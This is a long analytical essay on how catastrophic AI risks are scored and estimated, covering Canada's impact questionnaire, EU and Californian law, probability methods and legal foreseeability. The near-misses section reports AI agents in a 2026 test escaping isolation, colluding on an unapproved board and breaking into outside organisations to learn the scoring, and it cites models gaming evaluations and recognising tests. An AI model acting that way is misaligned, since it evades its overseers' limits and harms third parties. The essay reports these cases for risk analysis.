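| 3 | Difficult to reverse | Years | III: "difficult to reverse and are ongoing" |
| 4 | Irreversible | Mostly perpetual | IV: "irreversible and perpetual" |

The published forms give one point for "reversible", one for "brief" and two for "months". The higher values are inferred, though the inference is strong. The older form's impact area had a maximum of 42 points. On IRCC's form, three "yes" answers in that area were worth 4, 2 and 4 points, which leaves 32 for the eight other scored questions. These cover reversibility, duration, severity (five questions) and whether the system decides alone. If the worst answer to each is worth four points, they total exactly 32.

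If the current form keeps these values, the mildest answers on irreversibility and duration together score 2 points and the most extreme score 8. That 6-point difference is 3.6% of the current maximum of 169, down from 4.8% of the older form's maximum of 126, so the two questions have lost about a quarter of their weight as the questionnaire has grown.

Each impact level covers about 42 points, so 6 extra points raise a project's level only if its score was already close to the next one. With "irreversible" and "perpetual" answers, the benefits project's score would have risen from 30 to 36 (24% to 29%), moving it from Level I to Level II. The work-permit project's score would have risen from 52 to 57, and it would have stayed in Level II.

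Other answers count as much or more. On the older form, a department got 4 points if its system connected to another IT system and 4 if it drew on several sources of data, while changing an answer from "reversible" to "irreversible" added 3. The 15% deduction for good mitigation removes more than 6 points from any raw impact score above 40, and a department can earn it even for an irreversible decision.

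Even the worst possible impact answers cannot take a project past Level II on their own. This case is artificial, since a real system would also score some points on other questions.

A more realistic example gives a similar result. A hypothetical tool recommends whether companies may drain wetlands, one of which is the last home of a species of frog. The table shows its score on the older form, using the published points and the inferred top values, alongside the scores of the work-permit tools.

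| Risk area | Wetland permits (invented) | Work permits |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 9 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 0 | 0 |
| Decision | 1 | 1 |
| Impact | 22 | 20 |
| Data | 3 | 22 |
| Raw impact score | 35 | 52 |
| Share of 126 | 28% | 41% |

The wetland tool gets the top score for irreversibility, duration and environmental damage, but its impact score is just two points higher than that of tools that can only approve applicants or pass them to an officer. Its overall score is 17 points lower because it uses no personal information and little other data. Both kinds of tool are in Level II, where the rules would let the system make the final decision.

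### How officials judge "reversible"

The benefits department explained its choice of "reversible" and "brief" with a paragraph about reducing the backlog, which it also pasted under several other questions. An earlier form from Employment and Social Development Canada for the same kind of model gave a proper reason. The model made a single decision about old, inactive claims, so it could not affect current or future ones. The department estimated that a claimant whose claim was wrongly closed would lose $300 in the median case and $900 on average.

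The department can pay that money at any time, but only if somebody notices the error. A claimant who doesn't know he is owed $300 has no reason to ask for a recalculation, and random checks will catch only some of the errors. The rest will probably be permanent, although the department was entitled to call the decision reversible. Officials would give a more useful answer if they had to say how an error would be discovered and how long that would take.

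IRCC explained its answers in more detail, saying that refused applicants have 90 days to reapply and can go to the Federal Court, and that it approves many people it has previously refused. It added that its tools cause no negative impacts themselves because they cannot refuse anyone.

The duration question is poorly suited to rare harms because its most extreme answer, even in the 2025 wording from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, is "Most impacts are perpetual". The drug-approval tool described earlier has a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting a lethal drug through, but most of its impacts would not be perpetual. An official could therefore reasonably choose "Impacts can last years", which scores one point lower. The reversibility question is not limited to most impacts, but it has no instruction to answer for the worst case.

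Both questions concern the effects of individual decisions, not whether the department could stop using the system. However, officials must say whether they have planned a non-automated alternative in case the system is unavailable for a long time.

### Level IV in words and in points

Under the directive, a project's score determines which safeguards apply, and irreversibility and duration contribute at most 8 of the 169 points. An irreversible and perpetual project could therefore remain in Level I, which goes up to 43 points. A project could also score 163 with the mildest answers to both questions. Appendix B, read alone, suggests that an irreversible decision would be Level IV, and the Secretariat's 2024 guidance encouraged that reading by describing the levels as "distinguished" by reversibility and expected duration.

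The Secretariat's 2026 page is more accurate because it lists duration and reversibility among several factors, including the system's context and the risk of its data. So the Secretariat corrected its description of the score rather than changing the score to fit the earlier description.

Changing an answer's weight would be technically easy. The Government of Canada publishes the questionnaire's source code, and according to its notes, each answer's label ends in its weight. For example, "item1-3" is the first answer to a question and is worth three points, so an editor would only need to change the 3. But a larger weight would still be added to the rest of the score, whereas a different rule could let the most serious answers set the level directly.

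### Rules that give irreversibility more force

The United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) put severity first. Under Principle 14, companies judge the severity of a harm by its scale, scope and irremediable character. Scale is how grave the harm is. In the definitions quoted by the Alan Turing Institute, scope is how widespread the impact is, or how many people it affects, and remediability is the ability to restore those people to a situation at least equivalent to the one they were in before.

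According to the UN human rights office's guide to the principles, one of these characteristics can be enough to make an impact severe. Unlike on the Canadian form, weak answers on the other criteria therefore don't offset a strong one. Severity also counts for more than probability, which mainly helps a company decide what to deal with first. The drug-approval tool would be a priority whatever data it used, because a death can't be remedied.

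Principle 24 also addresses part of Sunstein's problem. A company that cannot address every impact at once should start with the most severe ones and those that delay would make impossible to remedy. So a modest harm can move up the list if the chance to fix it is about to pass. The principle doesn't settle cases where acting and waiting would each cause a permanent loss.

Assessors cannot identify a catastrophe by irremediability alone, because one death is as irremediable as a million. If irremediability were enough to trigger the strictest safeguards, every tool that might contribute to a single death would need them. Assessors also need scope to distinguish a catastrophe from a single death, and the number of people affected does this better than Mantelero's measure, the share of a group affected.

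HUDERIA, a method for assessing AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, also uses these criteria. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted it in November 2024 as non-binding guidance. Assessors study the system's context and consult the people it could affect, then consider each harm's scale, scope, reversibility and probability. Reversibility is one of four basic judgments about each harm instead of one of 65 questions about a project. Because HUDERIA covers democracy and the rule of law, assessors can also record lasting damage for which no individual could claim compensation, such as damage to a court system or an election.

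Permanent damage that builds up in small steps is hard to rate under any of these methods. The Alan Turing Institute warns that cumulative impacts are often incremental and much harder to identify than harms a project causes directly. A ministry that automates its caseload in ten small steps could perhaps reverse each step soon after taking it, but not all ten after its experienced staff have left.

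The EU AI Act has the firmest rule on what counts as reversible. Before adding a use to Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, the European Commission must consider several criteria in Article 7, including how easily the system's outcome could be corrected or reversed with available technical means. An outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights does not count as easily reversible. An official could not get around this rule by citing an appeal process, as IRCC did when it rated its impacts reversible.

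The rule has limited force. Reversibility is one of eleven criteria, and the Act does not weight them. The rule treats a death the same way as a wrongful refusal that an office corrects within a week. It guides the Commission in deciding which uses belong on the list, not the organisations that later assess their own systems. The six elements that a deployer must cover in a fundamental rights impact assessment do not mention reversibility.

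## How can a harm that has never happened be given a probability?

Risk matrices, F-N curves and the comparison between publishing a model now and waiting a year all require a probability. There are no recorded AI-assisted attacks that killed thousands, so an assessor can't calculate the probability from past cases and has to estimate it another way.

### What a clean record shows

A model that never does the dangerous thing in 1,000 test runs could still do it at some rate above zero. If the model misbehaves in a fraction p of runs, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians look for the largest p that would still give a clean record 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

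If a harm doesn't occur in 1,000 test runs, the 95% upper bound on its rate is 0.3% per run. At that rate, a million customer runs would produce 3,000 harmful events.

| Clean record | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 test runs | 0.3% per run |
| 3 million test runs | One in a million per run |
| 3 years without an attack | 63% a year |
| 600 years without an attack | 0.5% a year |

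The shortcut is too crude for a three-year period, so the table uses the full formula. The last row matches Harm B, the earlier example with a 0.5% yearly chance of killing 100,000 people. Ruling out a higher rate would take about 600 years without such an event.

The clean record only rules out higher rates, so the true rate may be far below the bound, or zero. The bound also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, which is doubtful for AI models. Testers choose a set of prompts, while an attacker tries hundreds and keeps the one that works. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often exploit loopholes in evaluations and tell tests apart from real use. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, even a million clean runs put a bound only on its behaviour in tests.

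*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes the Bayesian approach, in which analysts combine a record free of the harm with a prior belief about its probability. Suppose an analyst thinks a yearly chance of 20% and one of 0.1% are equally likely. Five years without the harm would happen 33% of the time under the first and 99.5% of the time under the second, so her belief in the first should fall from 50% to about 25%. If she is instead evenly split between yearly chances of one in 1,000 and one in 100,000, five such years barely change her beliefs. A short record can be evidence against a high rate, but it can't distinguish between two small ones, and most of the disagreement about catastrophes is over small rates.

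### Borrowing a rate from similar events

An insurer with no record for a new driver uses the records of other drivers of the same age. The base rate is the frequency of past events of a given kind, and the comparison class is the set of events the analyst counts. For a new kind of harm, the choice of class can matter more than anything else in the calculation.

*Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) turns a model's written instructions for a biological weapon into a measure of expected harm. A statistical program predicts how likely someone is to succeed at each step. A simulation then runs through the steps many times and assigns each success a casualty count from historical data. To get a cumulative total, the method also needs a rate of attempts, for which it uses 30, the number of mass murders in 2017.

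Few mass murderers have ever tried to use a pathogen. If the true rate were one attempt every ten years, the total would be 300 times smaller, even with the same AI model. The assumed rate could also be too low, since a model that makes the work easier might attract people who would never have tried without it.

Jackson and colleagues also found gaps in past records. Incident databases often show that an attack happened but not which tools the attackers used, and the usual lists of software vulnerabilities leave out AI's part even when other sources confirm it. As criminals adopt AI, attacks made without it will become harder to find, and analysts will lose their baseline. *Dark Speculation* warns about the "Lucretius problem", the habit of assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen. Analysts who rely on a comparison class can easily make this mistake, because the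 class can only contain things that have happened.

### Near misses

Engineers also learn from precursors, events that could have led to a disaster but didn't. If a certain failure happens ten times a year and one in 1,000 such failures ends in disaster, the expected rate is 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 disasters a year, or one a century, even if none has happened yet.

Some precursors to catastrophic AI harm have now occurred. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published reports in August. METR found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged messages on an unapproved board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. That summer,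 Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

Within a few months, agents at two companies left the limits of a test and got into at least four outside organisations. Because this step has now happened, an analyst who had given it a tiny probability should raise that first number in the calculation.

They provide much less evidence about the second number, the chance that such a break-in ends in mass deaths. For that to happen, the agents would need to pursue something destructive, reach a system on which lives depend, and do it before anybody stopped them. Agents looking for a scoring program provide little evidence on any of these points. The count also depends on what companies choose to disclose, so the most open company may look the most dangerous. Jackson and colleagues observe that near misses in AI are generally poorly documented,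 and Hugging Face is an exception partly because an outside evaluator investigated.

### Building the disaster from its parts

A disaster that has never happened may consist of steps that have happened before. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which Jackson and colleagues describe as the first large-scale use of two techniques based on this idea. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards to the failures that could cause it. An event tree starts with a first failure, such as a loss of coolant, and works forwards through each safety system that might or might not stop it.

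If a disaster requires two independent events, A and B, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If either event alone is enough, the probability of disaster is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B).

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps six catastrophic risks in a similar way but without probabilities. For weapons of mass destruction, the path runs from a model with dangerous knowledge, through the release of an agent, to mass injury and death. Such a map helps people see where they could intervene, and an assessor can draw one before anyone agrees on a probability.

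The probability of an attack is hard to calculate from the probabilities of its steps, because the steps usually aren't independent. Suppose an attack needs five steps and an attacker with an AI model's help has a 10% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is 1 in 100,000 if the steps are independent, but 10% if any attacker who can complete one step can complete the rest.

- If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.
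- If the 10% reflects doubt about the model, so that there is a 10% chance it is good enough for every step and a 90% chance it is useless for all of them, the attack succeeds one time in ten.

If a harm requires five independent steps that each have a 10% chance, the chance of all five is 1 in 100,000. If the steps always occur together, the chance is 1 in 10, which is 10,000 times higher. The second case may be closer to the truth for AI, since a model that can write malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models nevertheless assume independence. Modelling the connections takes a lot of extra work, because each pair of parameters adds a connection to guess, and there are ten pairs among five parameters and 45 among ten.

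A path to harm that nobody thought of adds nothing to the estimated total risk. For that reason, participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that many current methods may produce only a lower bound on the risk. A regulator can't use a lower bound to confirm that the risk is below a limit.

### What one laboratory trial can tell an assessor

Researchers can directly test one step in the biological pathway, which is whether a model helps an untrained person do laboratory work. Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in February 2026 in which 153 novices worked in a biology laboratory, some with AI models from mid-2025 and some without. On the main measure, 5.2% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 6.6% of the others.

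Those percentages fit four successes among 77 people and five among 76, a difference of one success. A rough 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better. The best reading is that the models made no detectable difference, but the trial was too small to rule out a gain of 6 points, which would have nearly doubled the success rate.

The trial can still narrow an estimate. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) built a simple model that converts a measured gain in ability into a change in the risk of an attack. Righetti drew on historical cases, expert judgment and comparison classes, and considered what would follow if AI raised the share of science and engineering undergraduates with dangerous skills by 10 percentage points. The trial is evidence against a gain that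 large from mid-2025 models, at least for novices doing the tasks tested in the time allowed. Similarly, in an earlier exercise by the research organisation RAND, described in *Dark Speculation*, teams playing terrorists planned a biological attack, and a language model made little difference to their plans.

But models have improved since then, and no comparable trial has tested the 2026 generation. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts are concerned about a growing gap between what anyone can demonstrate about models and what the newest systems can do in practice. Measurement is harder still for laboratory work, which depends on skills that people learn by doing and rarely write down. Using the trial in 2027 as evidence about a 2027 model would repeat the mistake of treating clean test runs as a record of real use.

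### Asking experts: a model of cybercrime

When there are no past cases to count and no trials to draw on, analysts ask experts to estimate the probability, usually in rounds so that the experts can see each other's reasons and revise their estimates. But experts have predictable weaknesses. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* points out that they may give too much weight to a recent, well-publicised failure or a much-discussed theory.

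The most detailed attempt to do this for AI concerns hacking. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable institutions. For each, they multiplied four factors:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

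They further divided the chance of success by step of the attack. They first estimated each factor with little or no AI, using threat intelligence and past cases. Then they asked how each would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve particular tasks in two public tests. The tests were Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws.

The researchers invited 43 security experts, and nine accepted. The nine covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, because a scenario could require up to 50 estimates from each person in each of two rounds, all with ranges and reasons. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers simulated experts by having a language model answer as five different security specialists, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. A computer then repeatedly picked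 an expert, drew a value for each factor from that expert's range and multiplied the values. This gave a spread of possible losses.

With the best AI systems of October 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing, and fell for top-level espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might slow down or mislead skilled attackers. But part of the fall came from the method, because the simulated experts also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which cut off the high values and lowered the average. A method can therefore leave out extreme losses because the people or programs supplying the numbers are overconfident.

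In the ransomware scenario, the human and simulated panels' estimates of the chance of success differed by less than 6% on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were sometimes 70% lower, and the increase in total risk based on the human panel's estimates was in places more than ten times larger than the simulated panel's. The average of the human panel's results was also higher than the middle half of those results, so a few very high draws accounted for much of that average.

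Small disagreements about the factors become large ones about the total, because the model multiplies the factors. If each of the four is twice too high, the total is 16 times too high. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the field as "still in its infancy". Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but they publish them so that experts can see exactly where they disagree, which is an advantage over a form that records only "high" or "low".

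Hacking is also an easier case than a pandemic because it happens every day, which gave the panel a baseline to adjust. An insurer can likewise check a flood model against flood records, but as Jackson and colleagues put it, waiting for the outcomes that would validate a catastrophe model defeats its purpose. Analysts can instead vary the inputs. An input matters little if changing it tenfold barely affects the answer, but if the answer changes greatly, the single figure is unreliable.

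### Forecasting panels

Another approach is to ask a panel for the final probability without using a model. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on short-term questions, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Although the participants had months to persuade one another, the median AI specialist's final estimate was 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%.

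The record of such panels on AI is mixed at best. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity predicted that AI would not match top virology teams at troubleshooting until after 2030, and testing then showed that it already had. Underestimating AI's abilities doesn't mean that these experts also underestimate the chance of a catastrophe, which depends on attackers and defences as well. But the error suggests that forecasts about AI go out of date quickly, so an assessment that relies on one should give the forecast's date.

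### Inventing scenarios, then pricing them

All these methods need someone to think of the harm first. *Dark Speculation* sorts catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet, and proposes a routine for moving events from the third group into the second.

*Dark Speculation* proposes a method borrowed from terrorism insurance. In a US Treasury exercise, insurers had to estimate their losses from a fictional car bomb that spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta, given the street corner, the time, the size of the bomb and the wind direction. Under the proposal, one team would write similar scenarios about AI, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate how likely each is and how much it would cost. An agency would add the results to the estimates for events that have occurred, publish the new total and start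 again with another scenario.

If the underwriters give one scenario a 0.1% chance per year and a cost of $100 billion, its expected loss is $100 million a year. An analyst who relied on history and had only a 50% chance of thinking of that scenario would leave out $50 million a year on average. The scenarios can also lower an estimate. Because the underwriters didn't write the story, they have less reason to be carried away by it, and may decide that a frightening scenario is close to impossible once they look at each step.

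The Treasury exercise is a weaker precedent than it seems, however, because insurers mainly estimate how much the bomb would cost them, not how likely it is. It shows that underwriters can estimate the cost of an imaginary event, but estimating its probability is harder. *Dark Speculation* acknowledges that the estimates can't be checked until a catastrophe happens, and that writers may keep producing scenarios that resemble ones they already know. It proposes a procedure and proves some results about it, but gives no probability for any AI disaster.

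### Are the numbers worth having?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on such estimates. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they consider three ways to justify a probability. A forecaster can use the frequency of similar events, as car insurers do, or a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroid strikes, or personal judgment. Human extinction through AI has no similar events to count and no such theory. That leaves personal judgment, and they think the resulting figures only express forecasters' feelings as numbers.

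They add that a good record on ordinary questions does not guarantee accuracy on rare events. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters, and the true chance of each is one in 10,000, probably none will happen. But there would be a 37% chance of that even if 1% were right, so the absence of disasters is only weak evidence that her estimates were 100 times too high. The 3/n problem therefore applies to forecasters' records too.

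Their argument is about extinction, and it is somewhat weaker for smaller catastrophes. There are past epidemics, terrorist attacks and computer crimes to study, and a trial can measure parts of the pathway to harm. Even so, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* notes that experts have heavily contested past estimates of how likely a biological attack is, because each rests on so many assumptions.

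People who favour estimates reply that refusing to give one amounts to using zero. An official has to approve or reject a system today, and if the assessment leaves out a catastrophe because nobody can put a number on it, the catastrophe adds nothing to the expected loss, just as if it were impossible. Canada's instruction to choose the lowest score when the answer is unknown has the same effect on the risk questions.

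The reply works against an assessment that leaves a harm out, but less well against Narayanan and Kapoor, who favour policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would be useful even if the risk were negligible. An official can also investigate any credible route to mass deaths, whatever its probability. Neither approach assumes that the probability is zero. But under both, officials will eventually have to consider a safeguard that is expensive and worthwhile only if the danger is real, and then somebody has to judge how likely the danger is. Bengio and colleagues call this difficulty an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early can lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed.

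### Giving a range

An assessor can give a range of probabilities instead of a single number, without treating any point in the range as the best guess. Philosophers and statisticians call this an imprecise probability. The assessor can then check whether the decision would be the same throughout the range.

Suppose experts agree only that the yearly chance of a $200 billion disaster is between one in 100,000 and one in 100. A safeguard that halves that chance is worth $100 billion a year times the original probability, so it breaks even at the probability where this value equals its yearly cost.

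| Yearly cost of the safeguard | Worthwhile if the yearly chance is above | Decision across the range |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 1 in 200,000 | Adopt it |
| $10 million | 1 in 10,000 | Depends on the probability |
| $2 billion | 1 in 50 | Don't adopt it on expected loss alone |

The experts' estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, but the difference matters for only one of the three safeguards, the one that costs $10 million. For that safeguard, a cautious regulator could act on the highest estimate or pay for evidence that would narrow the range. The regulator could also average the estimates, but the highest ones would largely determine the decision.

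Jackson and colleagues reach a similar position from the modelling side. Their workshop participants suggested that, when data are poor, modellers should aim for the right order of magnitude and build several models with different assumptions, as weather forecasters do. Two models might give very different estimates of yearly damage but still identify the same safeguard as the most helpful, and that may be all an organisation needs to know. A regulator checking an AI model against a risk limit needs more, usually a cautious upper estimate of the risk, because a lower bound could make a dangerous model look acceptable.

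Someone still has to choose the ends of the range. A range of 0% to 100% is always correct but gives no information, while a narrow range may be a guess made with false confidence. In Murray and colleagues' study, some security experts gave wide ranges when their answers were a long distance from the group's, as they should. For others, the width of the range had almost no connection to that distance.

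It helps if the assessor records what each end of a probability range depends on. The top of a range for biological attacks might depend on 2026 models helping novices much more than the mid-2025 models did in the laboratory. Another trial could test this, and if the 2026 models also made no difference, the top of the range should come down.

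## Does "reasonably foreseeable" exclude speculative AI risks?

The top of a probability range affects a decision only if someone was required to consider the harm. Many laws require this only for reasonably foreseeable harms, meaning those a careful person would have anticipated. Because no AI-assisted mass-casualty attack is on record, a company might argue that the risk is speculative and that it had no duty to assess it.

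That argument is weaker than it sounds, because an unlikely event can still be foreseeable. In 1951 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, heard the case of a woman hit by a cricket ball on a road outside the ground. Batsmen had hit the ball that far about six times in thirty years. The judges agreed that the club could have foreseen the accident, but thought a careful club could disregard so small a chance. In 1966 British judges hearing an Australian appeal held a ship's operator liable after the ship leaked furnace oil into Sydney Harbour and the oil caught fire. A fire was unlikely, but it could do enormous damage and the crew could easily have stopped the leak. A careful person therefore weighs the likelihood of a harm, its size and how hard it is to prevent.

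### Where the phrase appears

| Law | Wording | What the wording settles | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" | Which risks the provider of a high-risk system must identify | Wording unchanged, duty postponed |
| EU AI Act, Article 3(13) | "reasonably foreseeable misuse" | Which kinds of misuse that provider must consider | Unchanged |
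| EU AI Act, Article 3(65) | "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" | Which dangers of the most capable models count as systemic risk | Unchanged |
| California SB 53 | "foreseeable and material risk" | What counts as a catastrophic risk | In force since January 2026 |
| Colorado's 2024 AI law | "known or reasonably foreseeable" discrimination | What companies had to report to the attorney general | Replaced before it took effect |

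Neither the EU Act nor the California law defines "foreseeable". According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026, the provider of a high-risk system must identify risks that arise when people use the system for its intended purpose and evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse. The Commission's *Article 3* page defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems.

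The drafting is unclear about which risks the provider must then address. One provision requires safeguards against the risks of intended use, which would leave out misuse. Another covers every risk the provider has identified and evaluated. The wider provision probably prevails, since evaluating misuse would be of little use if the provider could then ignore it. Under either provision, the duty concerns one system, not everything people might do with the model inside it.

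For the most capable general-purpose models, European legislators removed some of the doubt. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page lists dangers that international bodies have identified, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves, and loss of control over systems that don't follow human intentions. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty. Still, a provider would struggle to argue that a danger named in the law's preamble was unforeseeable.

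That definition also requires the risk to be "specific to" the capabilities of the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues consider three readings of those words and reluctantly conclude that a risk qualifies only if it is significantly higher with the most advanced models than with older ones. A risk that is high but roughly equal across old and new models would not count, however foreseeable.

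The 2026 amendments introduced a stricter test for a different harm. From 2 December 2026, they ban AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. If the provider didn't intend its system for this, the European Union regulation bans selling it only where the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. An inspector can check reproducibility by running the system, but can't check the risk of an outbreak this way because that would mean causing one.

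California's SB 53 leaves out "reasonably" and adds "material". AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the act in a database of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of three ways:

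- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm from information that anyone could find in substantially similar form without such a model. The act's opening findings record the legislature's concern about AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, so a California court would probably accept that such harms are foreseeable in general. A regulator might still have to show that a particular model posed a foreseeable risk.

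State laws on algorithmic discrimination have moved the other way. Colorado's 2024 act required companies to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination by high-risk systems and to carry out impact assessments (Shook, Hardy & Bacon, *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*). xAI sued the state, and in April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The governor signed a replacement in May, before the original had taken effect. The new law drops the annual impact assessments and the compulsory risk management programmes (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026, *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*).

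From January 2027, developers must instead tell deployers about known risks, according to MultiState's *AI Hiring Laws by State See Major Progress This Year* (2026). If developers must disclose only the risks they know about, one that never checked its product for bias would have nothing to disclose. In *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation*, Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) read Connecticut's 2026 law as also not requiring companies that use AI in employment decisions to conduct risk assessments.

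### The worst-case rule and its replacement

American environmental lawyers have argued for nearly fifty years about how improbable a disaster must be before an agency may leave it out of a review. In 1978, the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversees the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), issued regulations requiring agencies to obtain any missing information that mattered to their decisions. If an agency couldn't obtain it, or if the cost was exorbitant, the agency could proceed only after writing a worst-case analysis and indicating how probable the worst case was.

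In the council's example of the rule, if nobody knew how many young fish a cooling-water system would suck in, the agency had to consider that the whole local fishery might collapse. The rule therefore required a broader assessment when information was missing, whereas the Canadian instruction is to choose the lowest score when the answer is unknown.

Courts enforced the rule strictly. In 1983 a federal appeals court ruled that the Army Corps of Engineers had to analyse the loss of a supertanker's entire cargo in Galveston Bay, Texas, before permitting an oil port there. The same year another appeals court required a worst-case analysis of whether herbicides sprayed on Oregon forests might cause cancer, even if the chance was extremely low.

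The council replaced the rule in 1986 because it had concluded that worst-case analysis led to endless speculation and distracted from the consequences that mattered most to the decision. An assessor can always imagine something worse, so an opponent could always claim that the analysis had stopped too soon. The new rule still required agencies to obtain essential information if they could do so at reasonable cost. If they could not, they had to state what was missing and why it mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the impacts using generally accepted scientific methods.

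The 1986 rule still counted low-probability catastrophic impacts as "reasonably foreseeable", provided that the analysis of them was supported by credible scientific evidence, was not based on pure conjecture and was within the "rule of reason". The rule of reason limits an agency to analysis that would be useful for its decision. The supertanker spill would have met these conditions, because tankers had already spilled large cargoes and scientists could model where the oil would go.

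The Council on Environmental Quality also removed its advice on worst cases from *Forty Most Asked Questions Concerning CEQ's National Environmental Policy Act Regulations*, its 1981 memorandum for agencies. In the amended copy, the entry for Question 20 contains only its title and the word "Withdrawn".

The Supreme Court approved the change in 1989, in Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council. The Forest Service had agreed to let a company develop a ski resort in Washington State, and opponents said the agency had not properly considered the danger to a herd of mule deer. The appeals court had demanded a worst-case analysis. The justices unanimously disagreed, holding that NEPA itself had never required one and that the council had good reasons for dropping it. The 1986 rule still covered unlikely disasters, so the decision did not allow agencies to ignore them.

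### Terrorists at a nuclear plant

The next dispute concerned deliberate harm, which is closer to AI misuse than a tanker accident is. A company wanted to store used fuel in casks at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, and a local group wanted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to assess a terrorist attack on the casks. The NRC refused, arguing that an attack was too remote from its licensing decision, that nobody could calculate the probability, that the request amounted to a worst-case analysis, and that security secrets did not belong in a public process.

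In San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC (2006), the federal appeals court for the western states rejected all four of the NRC's reasons for not assessing the effects of a terrorist attack. The court noted that the NRC had been working hard to protect nuclear sites from terrorists since September 2001, which made it difficult to call an attack speculative. It also said that an agency that can't quantify a risk can still describe it in words, and that secrecy might limit what the agency publishes but didn't excuse it from doing the analysis. The NRC then assessed an attack and found no significant impact. Mothers for Peace challenged that finding in court and lost.

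A different appeals court reached the opposite conclusion in 2009, when New Jersey challenged the renewal of a licence for the Oyster Creek plant. The court asked whether the renewal would be a close enough cause of the harm from a terrorist attack. The judges thought it would not, because a terrorist's crime and the failure of every agency responsible for stopping it would come between the renewal and the harm. They added that the NRC had already considered the damage an attack might do. The NRC followed the 2006 decision only in the western states, so the same danger needed assessment at a plant in California but not at one in New Jersey.

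If courts and legislators applied the New Jersey reasoning to AI, they would exclude most misuse, because the harm always depends on a criminal's actions as well as the model. EU and Californian legislators have already rejected that reasoning in the laws described here. Article 9 expressly includes foreseeable misuse, and SB 53 requires only that the model "materially contribute" to a disaster.

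In 2012 the appeals court in Washington, DC, reviewed another NRC decision on used fuel and held that an agency must consider a harm's probability and consequences together. It may leave out a harm that is remote and speculative, or one whose probability and damage combined are minimal, but low probability alone doesn't justify leaving out a harm that would cause vast damage.

### What was left after 2025

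In 2023 Congress added the phrase to NEPA, which now requires agencies to cover the "reasonably foreseeable environmental effects" of their actions. It did not add the 1986 explanation that low-probability catastrophes can qualify. That explanation remained only in the council's regulations. In February 2025 the council announced it was withdrawing all of them, after President Trump revoked the 1977 executive order it had relied on for its power to issue binding rules. The withdrawal took effect in April, and agencies now rely on their own procedures and on the courts. The council's old memorandum is also marked as withdrawn in full.

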